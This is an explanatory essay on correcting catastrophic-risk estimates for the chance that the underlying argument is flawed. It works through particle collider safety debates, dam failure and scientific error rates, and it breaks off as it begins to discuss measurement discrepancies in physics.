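# Mixing a model's risk estimate with a fallback for the case the model is wrong

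## The formula and its three inputs

Quantitative risk assessments calculate the probability of some harm. Engineers make them for nuclear reactors, astronomers for asteroid impacts, and in recent years researchers have made them for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence. Each calculation rests on an argument that can be wrong. A theory may not hold where the scientists applied it, a model may leave out something that matters, or somebody may have mixed up two units. The resulting figure is the probability of the harm assuming the argument is right. To drop that assumption, one estimates the probability again for the case in which the argument is wrong, then averages the two estimates, weighting each by how likely its case is.

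*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) introduces the problem with an imagined report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The paper argues that a reader would be naive to accept this figure, even if the report's reasoning looks watertight. Out of a billion arguments that looked just as watertight, many would contain a hidden mistake, so the chance of a mistake in this one could easily be far higher than one in a billion.

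### Two ways for the catastrophe to happen

Probability here means degree of belief. The usual way to measure one, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), is by a fair bet: a person believes in an event to degree p if p is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks ten cents a fair price for a ticket worth a dollar in case of rain believes in rain to degree 0.1. Nobody has to place the bet, which is just as well with catastrophes. (The encyclopedia mentions a man who bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that the world would end, for a prize of a million pounds.)

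A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given B. It is defined as the probability that A and B both happen divided by the probability of B. A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6, but the probability is 1/3 given that it lands on an odd number.

Now let X be the catastrophe, with a stated definition and a time limit. The argument in the report is either sound or flawed, and it cannot be both. So X can happen along with a sound argument or along with a flawed one, and the two probabilities add up:

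P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and sound) equals P(X | sound) times P(sound), and the same goes for the other term. Hence

P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed)

Three numbers settle the right-hand side. The model estimate, m, is P(X | sound). The chance of a flaw, q, is P(flawed), which makes P(sound) equal to 1 − q. The fallback estimate, f, is P(X | flawed), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument turns out to be no good. With these names the formula becomes the mixture

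P(X) = (1 − q)m + qf

The formula is mathematically uncontroversial. Anyone whose beliefs obey the rules of probability already satisfies it, even if they have never thought about q or f.

Setting m equal to the figure printed in the report is a step that needs a reason, and the reason is deference to experts. Someone who regards the local forecaster as an expert on the local weather, and who hears a 10% chance of rain, will normally adopt 10% as their own belief. Philosophers write this as a rule: given that the expert's probability is x, mine is x too. A reader who supposes that the one-in-a-billion argument is sound can defer to its authors in the same way. If the reader knows something relevant that the authors did not, the rule no longer applies, and m is no longer simply the printed figure.

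### The one-in-a-billion report

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, so they set the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They think the catastrophe is highly unlikely even if the argument fails, so they also set the fallback at one in a thousand. The first term of the mixture is then 0.999 × one in a billion, or just under one in a billion. The second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

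Nearly all of the probability now comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed rather than sound. Refining the model further would also be wasted work. If the scientists brought m down from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the mixture would stay at one in a million. Even if they concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, making m zero, qf would remain.

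Both figures of one in a thousand are assumptions, though, and the result is only as reliable as they are. With q unchanged and f at one in a million, the mixture comes to about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog *Reflective Altruism*, criticizes what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, which is to assign a modest-looking probability, such as 1%, to an implausible claim without substantial new evidence, and then rely on the enormous stakes to make the case. A fallback of one in a thousand would be open to the same criticism if someone used it for a real decision without saying where it came from.

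*Advancing Certainty* (2010), a post by the pseudonymous komponisto on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about q. The probability that one's model is wrong is itself a belief and needs grounds like any other. Komponisto thinks Lord Kelvin's calculation that evolution by natural selection was impossible is poor grounds, because scientists can find out what went wrong in such cases and stop doing it, after which the old failures are no longer a fair comparison. This argument affects only what one may put into the formula. Komponisto is right that q needs grounds, but the rate at which published calculations turn out to be mistaken is the kind of grounds the post asks for, and fixing known errors does little to remove unknown ones.

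Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper, which might itself contain a mistake. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take risk reports at face value, then the reader should put the risk at 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. This is roughly one in ten million, still a hundred times the figure in the report.

### Which way the correction moves the estimate

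Subtract m from the mixture and what remains is the size of the correction:

(1 − q)m + qf − m = q(f − m)

Since q is never negative, the sign depends on f − m alone. Where there is any chance of a flaw at all, the correction raises the estimate exactly when the fallback is higher than the model estimate, and lowers it exactly when the fallback is lower. The chance of a flaw decides how far the estimate moves and has no say in the direction. Here is the mixture for three model estimates and two fallbacks, with q at 10% throughout:

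| Model estimate (m) | Mixture if f = 0.1% | Mixture if f = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10% | 9.01% | 14% |
| 95% | 85.51% | 90.5% |

Both fallbacks raise the estimate in the top row, by factors of 100,000 and 50 million, and lower it in the bottom row. In the middle row, the direction depends entirely on a number that the calculation does not provide.

This gives an exact answer to the objection, considered by Ord and colleagues, that doubt about an argument makes the risk more uncertain but gives no reason to think it higher, since the truth could just as well lie below the estimate. Ord and colleagues concede this for arbitrary cases but reply that they are dealing with extremely low values of m, where practically any fallback will be higher. (Their preprint has P(X | A) at this point, where A means that the argument is sound, but the reasoning requires P(X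 | ¬A).) They add that the effect is reversed for extremely high estimates.

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, works through a case of that reverse kind. A statistical model gives the incumbent in an election a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Here f is about 50%, roughly what one would have said before seeing the model. Only strong information could justify moving so far from 50%, and if the model is flawed, its information was weak. This holds even though a bug could have made the figure too low as easily as too high. Alexander compares it to the same figure coming from an insane person's hallucination of an angel, which nobody would accept just because it was equally likely to be too high or too low. If q is 1%, the mixture is about 99.5%, and the chance of an upset rises from one in a billion to one in 200.

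Alexander takes the fallback to be the probability one would have given without the argument. A commenter under *Advancing Certainty* does much the same for a lottery, reasoning that a wrong calculation gives no positive information about the right answer. If that fallback is correct, a reader's confidence in an argument limits how far it can lower a probability. Suppose the reader is 99% confident in the argument. Even if it concludes that the event is impossible, the mixture is still 1% of the reader's earlier probability, so the argument can cut the probability by at most a factor of 100. Alexander had in mind forum commenters who put the chance that a particle collider would destroy the world as low as one in 10²⁵.

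The correction can be zero even when m is tiny. Alexander's example is a lottery with a billion players, one of whom is Bob. The lottery might be rigged, which would make the simple model wrong, but there is no more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else. His chance of winning given a flaw is therefore still one in a billion, so f equals m and the correction is zero whatever the value of q. Ord and colleagues address a related worry, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that this won't end the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the expected losses cancel. The one-in-a-billion report differs from Bob's ticket because its low figure depends on the argument, and if the argument is flawed there may be no other reason to think the probability is low.

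At the other extreme, one can assume the worst and set f to 1. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies this approach for safety software of the kind that shuts down a nuclear reactor. An expert has confidence 1 − x that the software fails on no more than a fraction y of demands, the occasions when the plant needs it, and claims nothing more. (Here x is doubt that the bound holds, which differs slightly from doubt that the argument is sound, but the algebra is the same.) If the software is assumed certain to fail whenever the bound doesn't hold, the probability of failure on the next demand is (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy, which is never smaller than x. To claim a failure rate of one in a thousand, the expert must, for example, be 99.91% confident that the rate is no more than one in ten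 thousand. Bishop and colleagues find this too harsh to be useful until the software has a record. With 99% confidence in a rate of no more than 0.0005, the expert can claim only about 0.0105 at first, but 0.00057 after fifty demands without a failure. Such a record can't be built up in the same way for a catastrophe that would kill the people running the trial.

### What counts as flawed

An argument is sound if its theory, model and calculations are all good enough for the precision its conclusion needs, and flawed otherwise. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A mistake alone does not make an argument flawed, because almost every long calculation contains one, if only a rounding error. Ord and colleagues ask for theories and models that are adequate rather than correct, meaning that they predict the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Newtonian mechanics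 is false but adequate for many purposes, though not for the orbits of electrons. A climate model that gets only global temperature right may be adequate for one question and useless for another that depends on local rainfall.

How precise the conclusion needs to be is partly a choice, and that choice affects both q and f. In the earlier example, q and f are both one in a thousand. Suppose a further 10% of such arguments contain a minor slip that makes the true risk two in a billion instead of one. A strict reader counts these as flawed too, which raises q to 10.1%. But in most of the cases now counted as flawed, the catastrophe is hardly more likely than reported, so f, the average risk across all of them, drops from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand. The product qf barely changes, and the mixture is still one in a million.

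Taking q from one standard of error and f from another is a mistake. For example, someone might read that a tenth of papers contain errors, and estimate the risk at one in a thousand if there is a *serious* error. Multiplying the two gives one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times too high.

The formula resembles the common practice of averaging several rival models, each with its own weight and estimate. But here the second case has no model, because "flawed" covers every way the argument might fail, including ways nobody has thought of. The value of f therefore has to come from somewhere else.

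### A calculation built as a chain

For many catastrophes there is no physical theory from which to compute m, and forecasters split the event into steps instead. Take a dam above a town, and let X be a dam failure that kills residents within the next fifty years. An engineer might reason that an extreme flood has a 50% chance of arriving in that time, that the dam gives way with probability 40% given such a flood, and that the town fails to evacuate in time with probability 50% given both. The chain rule of probability says to multiply, as long as each figure is conditional on all the earlier steps:

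m = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

An estimate of this form is a decomposition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI is one with six steps.

Two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse in a chain of estimates. m already includes the 60% chance that the dam survives the flood. The chance that the 40% figure is wrong, or that an earthquake could break the dam without a flood, belongs in q. Doubts of this second kind add up as the chain gets longer. If each of the three figures has a 5% chance of resting on a serious mistake, q could be as high as 15% before counting earthquakes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains the same calculation for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. To keep 95% confidence in the top claim, every probability assigned lower down must be at least 95%, and if one is exactly 95%,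 all the others must be 100%.

If q is 15%, the engineer's estimate of 10% falls to 8.8% with a fallback of 2% and rises to 13% with a fallback of 30%. The fallback might be 2% because dams of this type have rarely killed anyone, or 30% because the valley lies on a fault.

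## Particle colliders: the case the formula was built for

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which accelerate two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, collides gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, mostly collides protons, at much higher energies. Physicists have argued carefully that neither machine can destroy the Earth. Because m is tiny, the combined risk estimate depends almost entirely on qf, and the harm would be so enormous that even a small qf matters.

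### Three feared events

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a lower state, and the resulting bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay.

Another fear concerns strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain up and down quarks, and strange matter would also contain strange quarks. Some theorists have speculated that it would be more stable than ordinary matter. In that case, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, would be dangerous if it had a negative charge. It would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until the whole Earth had become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

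If space has hidden extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at short distances for a collision to produce a microscopic black hole. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once. The fear is that it might not, and would sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.

The standard answer to all three is that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. In CERN's own safety assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the LHC's collision energy. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to host about 10¹⁷ collisions in its planned life, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme on Earth about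 a hundred thousand times. Across all the stars in the visible universe, they have done so about 10³¹ times.

The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and may leave the Earth or break up before it can do harm. A head-on collision between two beams can leave its product almost at rest. This difference matters a great deal for strangelets and black holes, but not for vacuum decay, because the bubble expands at the speed of light however it starts.

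### The Brookhaven figures

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close the loophole for strangelets by looking for places where nature makes slow ones. Occasionally two heavy cosmic rays of nearly equal energy collide almost head-on in open space. A strangelet from such a collision would stop in the thin gas between the stars, end up inside a new star when the gas collapsed, and convert the star in an explosion like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years. If strangelets add at most half as many again, the probability that one gold collision makes a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Brookhaven planned 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives a bound of 2 in a billion per year.

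Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. Five hundred million is one divided by the upper bound on the yearly risk, 2 in a billion. If the yearly risk were that high, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found a similar problem in Brookhaven's own review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000). The review rests mainly on theoretical arguments that disaster is "firmly excluded", but its first version also gave bounds based on the survival of the Moon. It described some of these bounds, including a risk of about 1 in 10,000 over ten years, as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent objected, the reviewers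 dropped the phrase and recalculated. Their new bounds for the collider's ten-year life ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions, and they now declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

Kent measures the risk by the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by a world population of about 6 billion. Over ten years, the main bound from Dar and colleagues allows 120 expected deaths, and the weakest Brookhaven bound allows 60,000. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd". Kent argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. Under British nuclear waste policy, the risk of an event that might kill about five people should be below one in a million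 per year. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, a million times stricter than the bound Dar and colleagues found.

The figure of 120 comes from a bound, which is the largest risk consistent with the observations. It is not a forecast, and Kent thinks the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. But the bounds also rest on assumptions, and Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) lists ways they could fail. One is if strangelets live longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. As the law professor Eric Johnson explains in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a strangelet from the collider would then have time to reach matter and start growing, while almost none of those produced in space would last long enough to end up in a star. In that case, even a correct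 supernova count could not be used to limit the estimate of the danger.

### Why survival is weak evidence

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identifies a different gap. The Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years is only weak evidence against planet-destroying accidents, because nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed. If such accidents destroyed all but one in a million inhabited planets, people on a surviving planet would still look back on a long, quiet past, just as they would in a safe universe.

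The remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice it. Every planet from Mercury to Neptune is still there, and so are many stars more than 10 billion years old. The supernova count of Dar and colleagues also meets this condition. Vacuum decay is harder to check this way, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light arrives without warning, and nobody can see the places it has already destroyed.

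To bound the risk of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles of vacuum decay regularly wiped out regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble arrived. The Earth's late date implies, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven review, natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times more often than colliders would, so Tegmark and Bostrom set the bound for colliders at one in a trillion per year.

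Kent (2005) promptly objected to this correction in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, arguing that a planet's formation date gives no information about dangers that begin only once the planet exists. A black hole that passed through the neighbourhood before Earth formed would be long gone. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, where the objection is much weaker. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. On the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, natural disasters would outnumber collider disasters by only ten to one, which raises the risk figure from one in a trillion to one in ten billion. Keeping the lower figure would require showing that the probability of those assumptions being right is tiny compared with one in a trillion,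 and nobody had shown this.

Ord and colleagues stress that Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years by the time Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap in the safety argument. That is fair evidence that q is substantial, even in careful physics. The episode is also some evidence for a smaller f, because physicists repaired the argument and no danger turned up.

### The calculation for the Large Hadron Collider

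For the LHC, Ord and colleagues turn the question round and ask what q and f would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Let L be the largest acceptable number of expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the condition is

6.5 billion × P(X) ≤ L

The mixture is never smaller than its second term, qf, so qf can't exceed L divided by 6.5 billion. If L is 1,000, qf must stay below about 1.5 in ten million, and if q is also one in 10,000, f must be below 0.15%.

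Of the inputs to this calculation, only the population is a fact. Ord and colleagues chose the limit of 1,000 deaths for illustration, and they assumed a q of one in 10,000 for the sake of argument, calling it generous to CERN. With a limit of 10 deaths, f would have to be below 0.0015%. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Kent crudely estimates that the loss of the Earth would prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting them would make the condition more than ten million times stricter.

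They offer no estimate of f. They say that few would dispute how little anyone knows about it, and conclude that a value below 0.15% needs a substantive argument. A value above 0.15% needs one too, and an argument for a lower value is easier to make than they imply. Under ordinary general relativity, the LHC can't make black holes. Someone might give a 1% chance to extra dimensions of the right size, and a 10% chance that the resulting black holes would be dangerous if the safety argument had failed. That would make f 0.1% for this scenario, just under the threshold. Both percentages are invented, and f also has to cover dangers nobody has thought of, so this example doesn't show that the LHC is safe. The calculation does show that CERN needed a view about f, whether or not it stated one.

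### Stacking one argument on another

The best way to lower q is to add arguments that don't fail together. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives three arguments against the black hole disaster, and the second and third each cover cases where the previous one might fail.

The first argument for safety is that a black hole made by colliding quarks should decay into ordinary particles after about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. In quantum mechanics, any decay that no law forbids will occur, and no known law forbids this one.

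Suppose this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would start out electrically charged, because quarks are charged. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would slow down in matter like other charged particles and stop inside the Earth or, if they were too heavy for that, inside the Sun. Both have survived billions of years of this. Tegmark and Bostrom distrust this kind of evidence, but the survival of other stars like the Sun can be used instead. The danger therefore requires black holes that lose their charge but never evaporate, and the known process for losing charge depends on much the same quantum principles as evaporation.

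Suppose the black holes are stable and neutral anyway. How fast one could grow depends on how far the extra-strong gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer to grow than the solar system has left. If it reaches further, cosmic rays would have produced black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones. These black holes would have destroyed the stars long before they reached their observed ages. The evidence from dense stars holds down to about 1.5 nanometres, so both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

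To see what stacking can do, suppose that each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, two arguments fail together with probability 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. Now suppose instead that two arguments share an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false, and that each has about another 0.5% chance of failing by itself. Both then fail together with probability 0.5% plus about 0.0025%. The second argument has cut q by half, where an independent one would have cut it a hundredfold. Here is what this does to the LHC calculation with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths:

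| Arguments | Chance that all are flawed (q) | Largest f within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 0.0015% |
| Two, sharing an assumption | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| Three, independent | 0.0001% | 15% |

However, an f that was right for one argument can't be reused in the later rows of the table. Each failure removes a reason to expect safety, so f should be higher after three failures than after one.

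The real arguments are not fully independent. Decay and charge are linked, but in a way that helps the safety case. If the theory of evaporation is badly wrong, the process by which black holes shed their charge probably fails too, so they stay charged and the argument about stopping them holds. Giddings and Mangano admit, though, that present knowledge doesn't strictly rule out black holes that discharge without evaporating. The astronomical evidence is a weaker point. Johnson (2009) notes in *The Black Hole Case* that the safety case relies on eight white dwarfs, and that a single 2007 paper is the only observational source for five of them, so a mistake in that paper could remove all five. Writing about Brookhaven, Kent warned more generally that bounds from astronomy still depend on theory, so an error in the theory could undermine both kinds of argument.

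### The physicists' side

Ellis and colleagues found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC. On black holes they follow Giddings and Mangano. On strangelets they add an argument that doesn't depend on anything having survived. A collision between heavy nuclei briefly creates temperatures of more than a trillion degrees, and a strangelet would melt because its binding energy is similar to that of an ordinary nucleus. They compare making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Measurements at Brookhaven support the comparison, since the proportions of different particles from gold collisions match a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. The surplus nucleons needed to make a strangelet are also spread more thinly at the LHC's higher energies.

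This argument was necessary for the LHC because Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for its lead collisions. That raises their bound on the risk from 2 in a billion per year to roughly one in 10,000 per year. They had recommended improving the bound or relying more on the theory of such collisions.

CERN's physicists do not seem to have published a direct reply to Ord and colleagues. The closest they come is in remarks collected in Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). At a 2008 conference in Oxford, Mangano gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a certain white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. This figure assumes that the physics of white dwarfs and cosmic rays is right, so it is part of the calculation of m and does not change q.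 Jos Engelen, then CERN's chief scientific officer, said that officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small. He compared it to the chance that a pen will fall through a table, which is slightly above zero under quantum mechanics.

A respectable reason for avoiding numbers is that the public tends to read an upper bound as an estimate. Kent also insists on distinguishing the two. But the pen is a poor comparison, because its tiny probability comes from a theory that everyone in the debate accepts, while the worry about the LHC is that the theory might be wrong.

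### The pencil objection

The worry that the method would forbid even dropping a pencil has a sharper version, which a commenter named Rob Adams posted under Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009). Adams invents the "pencilet": the true ground state of all matter is a pencil, and if one hits the floor fast enough, the universe turns into pencil. Give the physicists' case against pencilets a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and pencilets a 10% chance of being real if it is. The risk is then one in 100,000, and with 6 billion people alive the expected deaths come to 60,000. (Adams says millions, which is a small exhibit in favour of q.)

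Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, the risks of dropping a pencil and not dropping it cancel. That is good enough for an ordinary pencil, but it works less well for the pencilet, because Adams has supplied a mechanism that makes dropping pencils dangerous and leaving them alone safe. Ord and colleagues can dismiss this mechanism only by calling it implausible, which is a judgement about f. The fault in the pencilet calculation is the 10%. Even if the argument against pencilets were flawed, they would still be something Adams made up for a joke, and anyone could make up equally good stories, including some in which the world ends unless people keep dropping pencils.

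So the reply works against the pencil but doesn't show that colliders are different. That depends on how well supported the mechanism is, and the black hole has much better support than the pencilet. It came out of published physics, and in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might produce black holes if extra dimensions exist. The claim that such a black hole would be stable has much weaker support. Running the LHC could also reduce risk. Another commenter, Randall, points out that *not* running it might deprive humanity of some technology that it later needs to survive, and Kent allows for benefits of this kind too. The quantity to compare with the limit is then qf minus whatever risk the experiment removes, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

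### Johnson's proposals for courts

Opponents of the LHC went to court, but judges dismissed the cases on jurisdictional grounds without considering the danger. Johnson asks how a judge who can't follow the physics should decide such a case. Cost-benefit analysis is little help. The judge and scholar Richard Posner tried it for the Brookhaven collider and found a net loss of $100 million, but Johnson changes two of Posner's guesses to values no less reasonable and gets a net gain of $1.1 billion.

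Johnson's 2009 article proposes that judges instead examine the people and reasoning behind the safety claim. They should ask whether the underlying theory is too new to rely on, whether the work is likely to contain ordinary mistakes, whether group pressure or wishful thinking could have misled honest scientists, and whether anyone had a personal interest in the answer. The 2017 article adds a test of consistency. For instance, the physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes essentially nonexistent, but wrote of the financial crisis that experts overlook unlikely events and have conflicts of interest.

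Applying these tests to CERN turns up several relevant facts. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two years later theorists showed that the LHC might. In 2003 CERN relied on the argument that any such black hole would evaporate. A leading theorist questioned that argument in 2004, and by 2008 the safety case relied mainly on evidence from stars. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 assessment worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper on which it mainly relied. Ellis later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", though his full remark was that every new speculation comes back to the cosmic ray argument.

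A judge could collect all of this evidence about q without understanding the equations, but almost none of it bears on f. Johnson agrees that a mistaken safety assessment would not make the LHC dangerous, but also writes that the ceiling on the risk is mostly the chance that the assessment is wrong. That ceiling is the risk in the worst case, where f = 1. A court that treated it as the actual risk would have to stop any experiment with a complicated safety case. Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC.

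### What years of safe running show

Brookhaven's collider started in 2000. The LHC collided protons at up to 8 TeV (trillion electronvolts) in its first run and at 13 TeV from 2015. The Earth's survival is only weak evidence that f was negligible, even before considering the survival problem, because survival was almost certain either way. If qf were 1.5 in ten million, the limit of what Ord and colleagues' example allows, the Earth would survive with probability 99.999985%, compared with 100% if the risk were zero.

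Safe running could still lower f. Suppose f was 0.15% before the collider started, with 0.1% for disasters that would strike within a year and 0.05% for slower ones. If survival counts as evidence, a quiet first year removes the fast disasters and leaves about 0.05%. On Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, survival doesn't rule out even the fast disasters, since nobody would have been left to record the other result. The risk of slower disasters remains either way. According to Johnson, at the growth rates Giddings and Mangano calculated, a black hole could take 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there is one extra dimension.

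Better evidence comes from experiments that could have turned out differently without killing everyone who might observe the result. Searches at Brookhaven found no sign of strangelets. Ellis and colleagues expected the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC to provide an initial test of the furnace model. Such measurements bear directly on whether the feared mechanism exists, so they could lower f even for someone who gives the Earth's survival no weight as evidence.

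The safety arguments hold for the energies at which physicists made them. For a proposed 100 TeV collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, re-examined black hole production, capture in the Earth and the evidence from dense stars. They could exclude charged stable black holes, but that exclusion does not cover neutral ones, which were also the harder case in 2008.

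## Estimating the chance that an argument is flawed

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues simply assumed a q of one in 10,000. To estimate it, they suggest looking separately at three parts of an argument. The theory is the general background science, such as Newtonian mechanics. The model applies that theory to the case at hand, for instance by deciding which planets affect an asteroid's path and how heavy they are. The calculation then works out what the model implies. Write T for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for a correct calculation. Then

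P(sound) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

and q is one minus this. With a 99% chance of an adequate theory, 95% for the model and 99% for the calculation, q is about 6.9%. Checking the arithmetic until it was certainly right would only bring q down to about 6%, because most of the doubt is about the model.

Strictly, the last factor should be P(C | M, T). Ord and colleagues use P(C) because a calculation can be correct whether or not the model behind it is good. That is true of a single calculation but less so of a whole project, because a more realistic model is usually harder to compute and people check a surprising answer more carefully than a welcome one.

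### One failure of each kind

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is the usual example of a failed theory. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way heat moves through rock to estimate an age of 20 to 40 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to the theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the rock. But part of the fault was in the model. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, showed without any new physics that if the Earth's interior could flow, the same temperature readings were consistent with an age of 2 or 3 billion years.

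Komponisto objected to the Kelvin example, arguing that scientists have since learned from such failures. Scott Alexander replied in the comments under *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that a physicist who knows about Kelvin's mistakes belongs in the same group as past scientists who knew about their own predecessors' mistakes and meant not to repeat them, a group that may well include Kelvin.

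The Castle Bravo test is an example of a failed model. On 1 March 1954, American weapons designers set off a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. The designers were experts in nuclear physics and had strong reasons to get the number right, but they had ignored a reaction in lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, that added greatly to the explosion. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

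A failed calculation led NASA to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, because Lockheed Martin's control software used imperial units and NASA's expected metric ones. (Ord and colleagues call the spacecraft the Mars Climate Observer, which is a mistake but not a flaw, since their argument doesn't depend on the name.) Software errors can also stay hidden until someone enters extreme values, as calculations about catastrophes tend to require. A search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it caused failures only with very large lists.

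### What the error rates count

Nobody has reliable statistics on how often risk assessments are flawed, so the available rates all come from elsewhere.

One source of evidence is how often journals retract papers they have published. Ord and colleagues cite a study of a medical database that found 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The raw rate has since risen. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 60 per 100,000.

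Many retracted papers were fraudulent, however. According to Popular Science's *Most Retracted Scientific Papers Are Pulled Due To Fraud*, Fang, Steen and Casadevall compared 2,047 retractions with the findings of outside investigators. They attributed 67% to misconduct and only about a fifth to mistakes, whereas Ord and colleagues had earlier cited a figure of 62% for honest error. If a fifth of the adjusted rate is honest error, the relevant range for a risk argument that nobody had a motive to fake is 0.02% to 0.2%. This range is a lower limit, because a journal retracts a paper only if the flaw is serious and someone notices it.

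Published statistics have a much higher error rate. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of statistical results. Most were rounding or copying errors, which seldom overturn a conclusion, so 11% overestimates the chance that a given result is seriously wrong.

Hospital dosing errors give a rough idea of how often people get simple sums wrong when accuracy matters. In the studies that Ord and colleagues collected, staff typically made errors in about 5% of drug administrations, and 15% to 40% of those errors concerned the dose. Roughly 1% to 2% of doses were therefore wrong, though not always because of arithmetic. Risk analysts are probably better at sums than busy nurses and have more time to check. Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are better by many orders of magnitude, and estimate one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

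Physics offers another kind of evidence, because physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement and other teams later measure the same thing. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. Bailey paired up measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference in each pair by their combined uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed the normal bell curve, a result above 5 would turn up about once in 1.75 million pairs. It turned up far more often:

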